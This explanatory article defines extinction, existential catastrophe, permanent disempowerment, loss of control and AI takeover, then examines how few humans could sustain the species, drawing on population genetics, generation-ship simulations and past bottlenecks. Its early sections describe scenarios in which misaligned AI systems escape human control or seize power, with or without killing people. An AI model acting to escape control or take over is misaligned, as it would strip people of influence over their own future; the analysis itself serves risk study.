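# How hard human extinction is, and how permanent disempowerment differs from it in arguments about AI risk

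## Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment: what the words mean

Human extinction means every human is dead and none will be born. Permanent disempowerment means people go on living, perhaps in great numbers and in comfort, but have lost all meaningful influence over what happens to them and to the world, with no realistic way to regain it. Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often mention the two together, and in some surveys specialists are asked for a single probability that covers both.

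Anyone who predicts human extinction has to explain how even people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations would die. Permanent disempowerment could happen with all of them still alive, but anyone who predicts it has to explain why neither they nor their descendants would ever regain power. Several other terms overlap with "extinction" and "permanent disempowerment", and writers use some of them loosely.

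### Catastrophe and collapse

Global catastrophe is the least severe category. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand such events, gives the usual threshold as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years. With about 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe at that threshold would kill 800 million, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, and leave 7.2 billion survivors.

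Civilizational collapse concerns what societies can still do, regardless of how many people remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe it as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization, and they set no numerical cutoff. Such a collapse can last for centuries and still end in recovery, even if today's states and technologies never return. Calling a collapse irreversible requires a reason why the survivors could never rebuild; their failure to do so by some date is weak evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that disruption implies collapse or that collapse implies extinction, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

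### Existential catastrophe

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes outcomes that some people survive, but only if the damage is permanent. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, which would be horrible but would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover.

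In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the lasting future they leave humanity: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilization intact but in a terrible form that nobody can change (unrecoverable dystopia). Permanent disempowerment is closest to dystopia, but it depends on who makes the decisions rather than on how bad life is. People who lived well under AI systems they could never overrule would still be permanently disempowered, while a human tyrant could impose a dystopia without humans losing power to AI.

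Not all human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. She adds that, from an impartial point of view, it would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species or were replaced by other beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord's "humanity" also includes successors to *Homo sapiens*. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as existential, explicitly assuming that no such successor carries humanity's prospects forward.

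How much of the future has to go? Greaves turns the question into an inequality. Let V stand for the expected value of the future: the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability and added up. An event is an existential catastrophe if

V(before the event) − V(given the event) > α × [V(before the event) − V(given immediate, painless extinction)]

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. So the yardstick is extinction, and an event qualifies when it is nearly as bad.

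Suppose the future as it stands is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. A worldwide dictatorship then makes the future worth 0 unless it is overthrown, which has a 1% chance of happening and would restore the full 100. The expected value falls from 100 to 1, so the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe on either choice of α. Greaves uses a case of this kind against the view that humanity's "potential" is the best future still possible. On that view, the dictatorship would barely reduce humanity's potential, because it could still be overthrown.

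Whether disempowerment is existential depends on the same arithmetic. If permanent rule by AI systems left a future worth 60, the loss would be 40, which would not count as existential even under the looser threshold. If it left a future worth 5, it would easily count. People who agree on every fact about such a world could still disagree about its value, because that depends on how much they think self-government matters and whose welfare they count. The inequality alone does not require the loss to be lasting, but Greaves allows adding that condition to keep attention on realistic cases, and Bostrom and Ord both intend it.

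One refinement of the definition concerns losses that most people don't notice at first. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes it will end. When the public learns the truth, its expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened years earlier, when the regime took over. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would cause, not merely what news of it would lead people to expect.

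### Disempowerment, loss of control and takeover

Disempowerment means that humans as a whole lose meaningful influence over what happens to them and to the world. For Sienicki and Sienicki, this influence is the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. People can keep it without supervising every decision, since they already delegate a great deal to machines and can take most of it back. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

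"Loss of control" is the more common phrase in AI policy, but people mean different things by it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That might include a single model that ignored its operators for a few hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines it more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

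Control that is extremely costly to regain is very different from control that is impossible to regain, because people may still regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plan on this distinction, and adds that even the impossible cases will not always end in extinction. In the broad sense, then, loss of control means only that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot bring them back under it. The loss may be partial or total, and temporary or permanent.

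Control over AI systems also differs from influence over the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers often assume losing the first leads to losing the second, without showing how. A company could lose track of a runaway program while governments, courts and markets carried on much as before. The reverse is also possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme passive case, in which machines outcompete people in work, decision making, art and even companionship, and people gradually lose influence without any AI system seeking power. It argues that this loss would be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to extinction because human flourishing needs resources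 on a large scale.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people intended, seize effectively all power. The term sounds abrupt, but a takeover could also take time. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* uses "loss of control" for the scenario that safety work should avoid, where many others would say "takeover". Both terms leave open whether people die or survive without power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover would kill a large share of people but probably not all.

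A few cases show how the categories cross.

| What happens | Human extinction? | Permanent disempowerment? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 99% of people and the survivors rebuild | No | No | No |
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | No, since nobody survives | Yes, unless worthy successors live on |
| AI systems seize power, spare most people and keep it for good | No | Yes | Only if it costs most of the future |
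| AI systems seize power and people win it back ten years later | No | No | No, if the future recovers |
| Institutions hand decisions to AI until nobody can take them back | No | Yes | Only if it costs most of the future |
| A human dictator uses AI to rule the world for good | No | Arguably not, since a human still rules | Yes, if life stays bad enough |

The probabilities of these outcomes can be added only if the outcomes don't overlap. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and permanent disempowerment of survivors a 10% chance can add the figures, because the two cannot both be the final outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki also use a broader category, the permanent loss of human agency, which can include extinction. Adding its probability to that of extinction would count some futures twice.

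### What it takes to reach zero

Mortality figures that sound total leave a surprising number of people alive.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | Survivors in a city of 10 million, if deaths fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 1 million |
| 99% | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 10 |

Each further step toward extinction adds fewer deaths but requires killing people who are harder to reach. Raising the death toll from 99% to 99.99% of the population means killing another 79 million people, about 1% of the original population. Those 79 million may have survived because they live far from any target, have their own food, carry some resistance to the disease, or have stayed out of sight.

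As a rough calculation, if a disaster came in rounds and each round killed 90% of the remaining people, it would take ten rounds to bring the expected number of survivors below one. Assuming a constant 90% makes extinction look easier than it would be, because the people easiest to kill would die first.

However, extinction is easier if hazards combine, because a place that is safe from one may be exposed to the next. Jehn and colleagues found nowhere on Earth that is resilient against every kind of global catastrophe they reviewed. A catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone directly to cause extinction. The survivors can die out later because they are too few, are too scattered or have too few children.

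### Why the headcount can mislead

A surviving group's prospects depend partly on its genes. Geneticists work with *effective population size*, written Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. In the idealized population, every adult has the same chance of becoming a parent. In real groups, some people have many children and others none, which speeds up the loss of variation, so Ne is usually smaller than the headcount.

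An unequal number of men and women has the same effect. With Nm men and Nf women, and children otherwise distributed at random within each sex,

Ne = 4NmNf / (Nm + Nf)

A group of 50 men and 50 women has an effective population size (Ne) of 100. With 10 men and 90 women, Ne is 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36, because half of the next generation's genes must come from the ten men. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) gives the rate at which genetic variation, measured as the expected share of people whose two copies of a gene differ, is lost as 1/(2Ne) per generation. This is 0.5% for the balanced group and about 1.4% for the other. The paper also shows that Ne doesn't fully predict how well a group keeps its distinct gene variants. One male and 99 females have an Ne of about 4, the same as two males and two females, but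 the larger group keeps more of its variants.

Uneven family size usually reduces effective population size (Ne) more than an uneven sex ratio does. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, calculates that even a 70:30 sex ratio leaves Ne at 84% of the number of adults. Where the variance in the number of offspring is four times the mean, Ne falls to about 40%. If 5,000 of the 8,000 survivors in the last row of the table were adults, and their family sizes varied that much, their Ne would be about 2,000. This assumes that they could all find one another, which is doubtful if one person in a million survived and the survivors were spread evenly across the Earth. Biologists' rules of thumb for a viable population refer to effective size, so the number of survivors alone does not show whether the species would last.

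That leaves two questions. How hard would it be to kill everyone, or to leave so few survivors that they die out too? And does the argument that AI poses an existential risk depend on extinction, or is permanent disempowerment enough?

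## How few people could keep the species going

A few hundred people living together could probably keep humanity going if enough of them were young and they could feed themselves. Fifty might too, but with much worse odds. In conservation biology, the *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting for a stated time. Researchers choose both the chance and the time, which is one reason published figures range from 15 for a species of turtle to several thousand for vertebrates in general.

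### What endangers a small group

Most people carry some harmful gene variants that do little damage, because a second, working copy of the gene makes up for them. Relatives tend to carry the same variants, so their children more often inherit two faulty copies. Geneticists call the resulting loss of health and fertility *inbreeding depression*. They measure inbreeding as the chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from one copy in a shared ancestor. *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) puts this chance at 25% for the child of a brother and sister and 6.25% for the child of first cousins. A small closed population can avoid marriages between cousins for a while, but everyone in it eventually becomes related.

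Loss of genetic variation harms a small group more slowly. Some variants disappear by chance, because their few carriers have no children or pass on only their other copy of the gene. The group may stay healthy for centuries and still lack a variant that would have helped some members survive a new disease.

Luck also matters more in small populations. Among ten babies, a split of seven to three or worse between the sexes happens about one time in three. Among a hundred, a split of 70 to 30 or worse happens less than once in 10,000. Luck matters in deaths too. A town would survive a bad winter that killed four young women, but the same loss could end a band of twenty.

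Finally, one flood, fire or epidemic can kill everyone in a group that lives in one place. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews ideas for spacecraft that would carry whole communities between stars. It points out that hunter-gatherers could often move away from a local disaster. If one band died out anyway, others carried on elsewhere, but no other group would remain if a single closed community died out.

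These dangers make one another worse. Hein and colleagues describe simulations of separate communities that each started with 1,000 people and had 210 years to grow. In one community, a random catastrophe left so few people of suitable age and sex that survivors struggled to find partners. Births fell, which made partners even scarcer, and the community collapsed.

### Where 50 and 500 come from

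The best-known thresholds in conservation genetics are effective population sizes of 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term. Both are based on how quickly a small population loses genetic variation.

In an idealized population of Ne adults, there are 2Ne copies of each gene, since everyone has two. Pick any two copies in the next generation. The chance that both came from the same parental copy, and so are identical, is 1/(2Ne). That is why variation shrinks by this fraction each generation. After t generations, a population that began with variation H₀ has

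Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

A population with an effective size (Ne) of 50 loses 1% of its genetic variation per generation, so about 90% (0.99¹⁰) remains after ten generations. With Ne = 500, the loss is 0.1% per generation, and about 99% remains after ten.

The formula does well on real genomes. Rogers and Slatkin (2017), in *Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island*, applied it to one of the last mammoths, from a small island population. The formula predicted variation of 0.00131 at sites where mutations have no effect, and they measured 0.00130. The test was not fully independent, because the population sizes they used were estimated from mammoth DNA.

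The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed the two thresholds in 1980. An Ne of 50 keeps the increase in inbreeding to 1% per generation, long the standard limit for avoiding inbreeding depression in the short term. An Ne of 500 is the size at which mutation adds genetic variation as fast as the population loses it. Franklin estimated from fruit-fly data that mutation replaces about 0.1% of the genetic variation in a typical trait each generation. A population loses a fraction 1/(2Ne) of its variation per generation, so loss and gain balance when 1/(2Ne) = 0.001, which gives Ne = 500. Above that size, a population can in principle keep its ability to adapt indefinitely.

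The formula also shows that a brief crash does less genetic damage than a long one. A population loses only 5% of its genetic variation in one generation at an Ne of 10, but 64% over twenty generations at that size. Survivors who had many children soon after a catastrophe would therefore keep most of their variation, although some rare variants would be lost immediately.

### The case for doubling the thresholds

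In *Genetics in conservation management* (2014), Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook proposed raising the thresholds to 100 and 1,000. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* (2025), by Ferreira da Silva, Borges and colleagues, explains that the lower figure is meant to limit the loss of fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, to 10% over five generations. The higher figure is meant to preserve the ability to adapt.

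Others defend the old rule. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size* (2025), a study of otters in Britain, names Ian Jamieson and Fred Allendorf among those who consider 50 and 500 sufficient. They object in particular to treating 500 as a line below which a population will soon die out. Franklin and colleagues also defended the rule in 2014. Frankham (2014) replied that their arguments did not justify keeping it and that even doubling the figures might not be enough, but conceded that the right revision was uncertain. *Long‐distance pollen and seed dispersal and inbreeding depression in Hymenaea stigonocarpa*, a study of a Brazilian tree, uses an intermediate short-term threshold of 70, taken from Caballero, Bravo and Wang.

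This dispute matters less for human extinction than for conservation. A factor of two is small next to the uncertainty about how many people would survive a catastrophe, and neither side gives the odds that a population below the threshold will die out. Livestock breeds can persist below it because breeders choose which animals mate. Hardly any breeds reach an effective size of 1,000, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* (2026), and the Swedish Mountain cattle in that study have an effective size of around 130.

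### From effective size to a number of people

Effective size is usually below the headcount, so a real population needs more adults than these thresholds, though how many more is hard to estimate. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* (Wang, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2019) cites an average ratio of effective size to headcount of 0.10 to 0.11 across 102 species. At that ratio, an effective size of 50 requires about 500 individuals, and an effective size of 500 requires about 5,000.

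The average may be too low. Waples shows that researchers can get a misleadingly low ratio when they follow a fluctuating population over several generations and mix two kinds of average. In one of his examples, the ratio is 0.4 in every generation, but the mixed calculation gives 0.11. The table uses ratios of 0.4 and 0.1 and ignores new mutations. The 0.4 ratio also matches the earlier example of very uneven family sizes.

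| Effective size (Ne) | Variation left after 10 generations | Variation left after 100 generations | Adults needed at a ratio of 0.4 | Adults needed at a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 37% | 125 | 500 |
| 100 | 95% | 61% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99% | 90% | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 2,500 | 10,000 |

A hundred human generations is roughly 2,500 to 3,000 years. Over that time, a small group of survivors would probably grow or die out rather than stay the same size.

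### Why some estimates are in the thousands

Surveys of wild animals, several of which Wang and colleagues collect, give much larger numbers than 50 or 100. David Reed and colleagues estimated the minimum viable size of 102 vertebrate populations and found a median of 5,816 adults and a mean of 7,316. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed 30 years of published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169. Barry Brook and colleagues found a median of 1,377 across 1,198 species.

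Writers on human extinction usually put the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people. Conservation biologists' estimates are higher, in large part because they set a stricter standard for survival. Reed and colleagues looked for the population that would have a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be over a thousand years. That target makes sense for a wildlife agency that wants a species to be safe. Someone asking whether humanity would survive a catastrophe may care more about whether a group has a decent chance of getting through the first century, after which it could have grown large enough to be out of danger.

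If a population faces the same risk of extinction in every generation, that risk must be no more than 0.025% for it to have a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. For a 90% chance of lasting four generations, the risk can be 2.6%, about a hundred times as high. In reality, the risk would fall as the population grew and rise as it shrank. But two people who agree completely about how dangerous small numbers are could still name very different minimum populations, because they require different chances of survival over different periods.

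Wang and colleagues estimated minimum viable populations of only 42 to 320 individuals, averaging 117, for 36 fish species in the Yangtze. They counted a population as viable if it had a 99% chance of lasting 100 years and kept 90% of its genetic diversity. They suspect that earlier studies assumed too much harm from inbreeding and catastrophes. Their own model leaves out catastrophes, so their figures are a baseline for ordinary conditions. Studies of single species also give low numbers: about 120 for Asian elephants, 125 for grizzly bears and, if one ignores inbreeding, 15 for bog turtles.

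None of these figures applies directly to humans. Humans reproduce slowly, which is a disadvantage, and Wang and colleagues found that longer-lived fish needed larger populations. But humans can store food, nurse the sick, move to new habitats and plan their families.

### Simulated crews on a journey of 6,300 years

The most detailed models of small, closed human populations come from people who study interstellar travel. A slow ship would take centuries or millennia to reach another star, so its crew would have to sustain itself for many generations with no newcomers.

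In 2003 the anthropologist John Moore thought a small crew would be enough for a 200-year space voyage. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, gives his figure as 150 to 180 people, while Hein and colleagues give it as 80 to 150. Moore wanted the crew to start as young, childless couples and have children late, which would mean fewer generations and less inbreeding. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people. Smith allowed for mutation, the random loss of gene variants and a catastrophe on the way, and he wanted about 10,000 people to arrive. Moore only wanted the crew to avoid serious inbreeding, and he expected the travellers to return to Earth, where they could find partners in a large population.

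Marin, an astrophysicist, wrote a program called HERITAGE to test both proposals. It simulates each person's life year by year, with births, deaths, infertility and accidents occurring at random, and repeats the voyage many times. He included a disaster that killed 30% of the crew in year 75. Moore's crew of 150 survived the 200 years but shrank to about 56 people, and about a fifth of the crew were inbred to some degree. Smith's crew of 14,000 shrank to 6,171, with almost no inbreeding.

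When Marin and Beluffi extended the journey to 6,300 years, both crews died out. The crew of 150 lasted about a tenth of the way and the crew of 14,000 lasted until about year 1,300, so having more than 90 times as many people only about doubled how long the crew lasted. They died out because of a fixed rule that women could have an average of two children, and only between the ages of 35 and 40. Some people were infertile and others died early, so each generation was smaller than the one before, and a larger starting population could only delay extinction.

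They then let the birth rules change with the size of the crew. The ship could hold 500 people, and whenever the crew fell below 90% of that, women could have an average of three children. When it rose above 90%, new pregnancies stopped until enough people had died. Even this failed if women could have children only from 35 to 40, because after some centuries too few people were in that age range at any one time. The population stayed stable if women could start at 33 or earlier.

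With these adaptive rules, childbearing from 32 to 40 and a complete ban on children between relatives, the size of the first crew made a great difference:

| Starting crew | Voyages that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 28 | 0% |
| 50 | About 50% |
| 68 | 94–98% |
| 98 | 100% |

The figure of 98 depends heavily on how the crew was chosen and managed. The founders were unrelated, about 20 years old and half of them women. The program matched people with new partners as needed instead of keeping couples together for life. It scheduled the one great disaster for year 2500, by which time every surviving crew had filled the ship and could easily absorb the loss. An early disaster would have been much more dangerous. In a sample of ten voyages that began with 60 people, three failed within the first thousand years and none failed later.

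Marin and Beluffi assumed a ban on inbreeding, which caused some crews to die out because nobody had a permitted partner. When they allowed inbreeding of up to 10%, which includes marriages between first cousins, crews of 60 reached their destination without trouble. Real survivors would probably marry their cousins if they had no alternative.

However, the program also left out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants, which is why Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit. The 100% success rate comes from only a hundred simulated voyages, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The simulations are good evidence that about a hundred well-organized people could last for thousands of years. But we can learn little from them about how often a hundred people who happened to survive a catastrophe would do so, since those people might be old, related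 to one another or mostly of one sex.

### Seals that recovered and mammoths that lasted 6,000 years

Hunters killed northern elephant seals for commercial use between 1810 and 1860, and by the 1890s people thought the species was extinct, but a small group survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico. In *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024) used the DNA of living seals to estimate that the effective population size was only 6 for about six generations. This fits an earlier estimate that 20 to 100 seals were alive in 1890. The population fell far below every threshold in the table but had recovered to about 225,000 by 2010.

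The seals were also lucky. Hoffman and colleagues, who call the species' persistence "a fortunate outcome", simulated the crash a hundred times for each of several limits on how many seals could live during the bottleneck. With a limit of 50, the seals died out every time. They died out in 98% of runs with a limit of 100 and in 41% with a limit of 250, and always survived with a limit of 500 or more. The limits of 100 and 250 best matched the known history, so the species may have had anything from a 2% to a 59% chance of surviving.

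No simulated elephant seal population died out when harmful mutations were removed from the model. In these simulations, chance deaths alone were therefore not enough to cause extinction without the harm from inbreeding. Living seals show no sign that inbreeding affects their weight, blubber or resistance to disease, probably because the population crash eliminated many of the worst mutations. But milder mutations became common, and another team found that inbred females still have fewer pups over their lives. Humans might do somewhat better with the same number of survivors, because a few male elephant seals father most of the pups, which makes the seals' effective population size very small.

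The woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, off Siberia, lasted much longer at low numbers. Rising seas cut them off about 10,000 years ago. Pečnerová, Palkopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *Mitogenome evolution in the last surviving woolly mammoth population*, found that all the later mammoths on the island came from a single maternal line. Marianne Dehasque and colleagues analyzed 21 mammoth genomes in a 2024 paper in *Cell*. Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues* reports that the island population started with at most eight animals and quickly grew to 200 or 300. It then survived for about 6,000 years.

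Geneticists disagree about whether inbreeding finally killed the mammoths. Rogers and Slatkin compared a late Wrangel mammoth with a mainland one from 45,000 years ago. They found 819 premature stop signals, which break a gene by cutting its protein short, in the island animal and 503 in the mainland one. They saw this as a sign of "genomic meltdown", in which a small population gathers harmful mutations faster than selection can remove them. The 2024 study had far more genomes and found that the most harmful mutations became rarer over time. Mild ones persisted, and the mammoths suffered from inbreeding depression for hundreds of generations, according to Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction*. Yet their numbers held steady until shortly before they died out, which suggests a sudden cause such as a disease or a change in the weather.

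The team had no good DNA from the last 300 years, which leaves a gap in that evidence. Vincent Lynch, a biologist outside the team quoted in Science News, considers the study strong evidence against a meltdown but does not think it rules one out. Mild mutations could also have left the mammoths less able to cope with whatever struck them. Either way, a population that stayed below 500 for its entire time on the island survived for longer than anyone could realistically plan, then vanished within a few generations.

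### Small human groups

People have lived in small bands for most of their history, but seldom in isolation. Hein and colleagues stress that hunter-gatherer groups of around 150 people always found some of their partners in other groups. When Moore simulated bands with no such contact, larger bands lasted longer, but all eventually died out. The long survival of hunter-gatherers is therefore only weak evidence that a single band could survive alone.

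Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific comes closer to a real test. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with a group of Polynesian men and women, fewer than 30 people in all. Ten years later, after murders, accidents and illness, only one of the men was still alive, along with several women and about twenty children. The community still grew to nearly 200 people by 1856, when the islanders moved to Norfolk Island. A few newcomers had joined, so the group was not completely closed. Polynesians had also lived on Pitcairn centuries earlier, but it is unclear whether they died out or sailed away before the mutineers came.

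Looking only at cases like Pitcairn and the elephant seals makes small populations seem safer than they are, because populations that die out attract less attention and leave fewer records. Joel Berger's study of isolated bighorn sheep herds, which Wang and colleagues describe, included herds that died out. Herds of fewer than 50 animals all disappeared within 50 years, while those of 100 or more generally lasted up to 70 years.

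A population that falls below a threshold is in greater danger, but it can still recover. If 300 people survived together and their numbers grew by 2% a year, slower than Pitcairn's did, there would be 5,000 of them after about 140 years. Anyone who expects a group of 300 to die out after a catastrophe has to explain what would stop it from growing, or what would strike it again before it had grown.

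## Two claimed near-extinctions: the bottleneck 900,000 years ago and the Toba eruption

Some researchers think that humans or their ancestors nearly died out twice, once about 900,000 years ago and again about 74,000 years ago, after the eruption of Mount Toba in Indonesia. If they are right, a change in climate or a large volcanic eruption can nearly wipe out humans, and our survival has been partly luck. Neither claim has held up well, although the first still has active defenders.

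### How genomes reveal past population sizes

A person's two copies of a stretch of DNA both descend from a single copy in some past ancestor. That ancestor tends to be more recent in a small population, because people there are more closely related. *Can genomic analysis actually estimate past population size?* (Bansal and Nichols, 2025) illustrates this by comparing an isolated village with a large city. The chance that the two lines of descent meet in any one generation is 1/(2Ne), which is also the fraction of its variation that an idealized population loses each generation.

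Mutations build up over time, so the number of differences between two copies of a stretch of DNA gives a rough date for their shared ancestor. One person's genome holds information about a whole population because its many stretches of DNA have different ancestors. Software estimates a date for each stretch and calculates how often lines of descent met in each period. It estimates a small effective population size for periods when many lines met.

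However, population size isn't the only thing that affects how often lines meet. Uneven family sizes push effective size well below the headcount, and divisions within a population can distort the software's estimates even more. Bansal and Nichols simulated one population that shrank from 150,000 to 30,000 and another that stayed the same size but consisted of two groups of 30,000 with very little migration between them. The software reported a recent decline in both. In the divided population, two lines in the same group often met quickly, which made the recent population look small. Further back, some lines in different groups could not meet until a migrant brought them together, which made the older population look large.

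Population growth can also look like a crash, because effective size can fall while the number of individuals rises. This can happen when a species spreads into new territory and a few individuals at the edge of its range become the ancestors of everyone there.

### A crash 930,000 years ago?

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method called FitCoal. FitCoal searches for the population history that best fits the sample's *site frequency spectrum*, a tally of how many gene variants appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. In the best-fitting history, the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed at that level for about 117,000 years.

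The team blamed a drastic change in climate. Zimmer (2023), in the *New York Times*, quotes their estimate that the crash removed about 98.7% of human ancestors, which implies roughly 98,000 breeding individuals before it.

Even if the figures are right, "near-extinction" may be too strong. An effective size of 1,280 is above the usual thresholds for long-term viability, and the headcount could have been anywhere from about 3,000 to 13,000, depending on the ratio of effective size to headcount. The genetic damage would still have been severe. At 24 years per generation, the bottleneck would have lasted almost 4,900 generations, enough to remove about 85% of the original variation, ignoring new mutations. But it would also be an example of a few thousand people surviving for 117,000 years.

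The first objection came from archaeology. In a commentary on the study, quoted by Popular Archaeology, Nick Ashton of the British Museum and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer argued that humans probably lived across much of Africa and beyond at the time, so whatever caused the bottleneck either had little effect on other human lineages or did not last long. Ashton also told Smithsonian Magazine (*Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*) that numerous sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the supposed crash. The team replied that the humans then living in Eurasia may not have been ancestors of anyone alive today. If so, the genetic result could still be right, but other humans were surviving elsewhere while our own ancestors were struggling.

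Geneticists then questioned whether the crash had happened. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, noticed that the signal of a crash appeared in African populations but not in others. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups had the same ancestors 900,000 years ago. If those ancestors had gone through a crash, both groups should show signs of it.

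Very different population histories can produce almost the same site frequency spectrum. Deng and colleagues constructed a history with only a mild decline whose spectrum closely matched that of the severe bottleneck. When they gave FitCoal the exact spectrum for the mild history, it wrongly reported a sharp crash. Two other programs, which used simulated DNA sequences instead of the spectrum, recovered roughly the right history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a model without it, even when both assume a single, freely mixing population.

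The method's developers replied to the critics in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They compared FitCoal with mushi, a program the critics had used, against a benchmark of ten billion simulations. FitCoal was faster and predicted spectra more accurately. It also detected the bottleneck in simulated populations that had gone through it, while mushi did not. The developers also argue that the date fits evidence from fossils and past climates, including the spread of early humans and a later increase in brain size.

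This is good evidence that FitCoal can detect a real bottleneck, but Deng and colleagues had shown that it can also report a false one. Mushi's failure matters less than it seems, because Deng and colleagues deliberately set Mushi to avoid sudden changes when they built their mild history. FitCoal's greater accuracy would help its case if they had tested it on a badly calculated spectrum, but they describe their spectrum as exact.

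A rival explanation for the patterns in human DNA is that our ancestors were divided into separate populations. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, used one genome from each of 26 populations and found that this fits much better than a single mixed population. In their model, two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 290,000 years ago, contributing 79% and 21% of the ancestry of people today. The anthropologist John Hawks notes that several other teams have reached broadly similar results with different methods. In the model, the group that contributed 79% went through a bottleneck soon after the split, while the other group was bigger and more stable. A severe crash in one group could therefore have left traces in everyone's DNA without bringing humans as a whole close to extinction.

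### Toba and the volcanic winter

The eruption of Toba, on the island of Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest of the past 2.6 million years. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, cite estimates that it ejected 2,800 to 5,300 cubic kilometres of rock, about a thousand times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Sulfur from such an eruption can form a haze high in the atmosphere that blocks sunlight. In 1992 Michael Rampino and Stephen Self proposed that Toba's haze had hastened the last ice age, and in 1998 Stanley Ambrose linked a "volcanic winter" to a crash in the human population.

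The cooling after the Toba eruption depended on how much sulfur reached the upper atmosphere, and estimates range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes. Recent work on polar ice suggests about 200 million, although nobody has found Toba ash in the same layer of ice to confirm that the sulfur came from Toba.

The genetic evidence for a worldwide crash is also weak. According to Hawks, the peoples of North Africa, Eurasia, Oceania and the Americas share a period of small effective population size between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago. Hawks attributes this period to the small groups that founded the populations outside Africa. Sub-Saharan Africans have no such pronounced dip, but they should have one if Toba nearly wiped out the species.

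People seem to have lived at Dhaba, a site in northern India much closer to the volcano, both before and after the eruption. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of stone tools in layers from about 80,000 to 65,000 years ago. A new style of small blades did not appear until about 48,000 years ago.

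The site's evidence for continuous occupation has several weaknesses. Its dates have margins of error of three or four thousand years, so its inhabitants could have died out and been replaced by people with similar tools. India has no known human fossils from the period, so Clarkson and colleagues infer from the tools that *Homo sapiens* made them. They found only six shards of volcanic glass, which researchers may have accidentally carried in from thick ash deposits nearby. The layers from before the eruption contained 719 artefacts and the later layers 132, which might reflect a smaller population or a difference in how the sediment built up.

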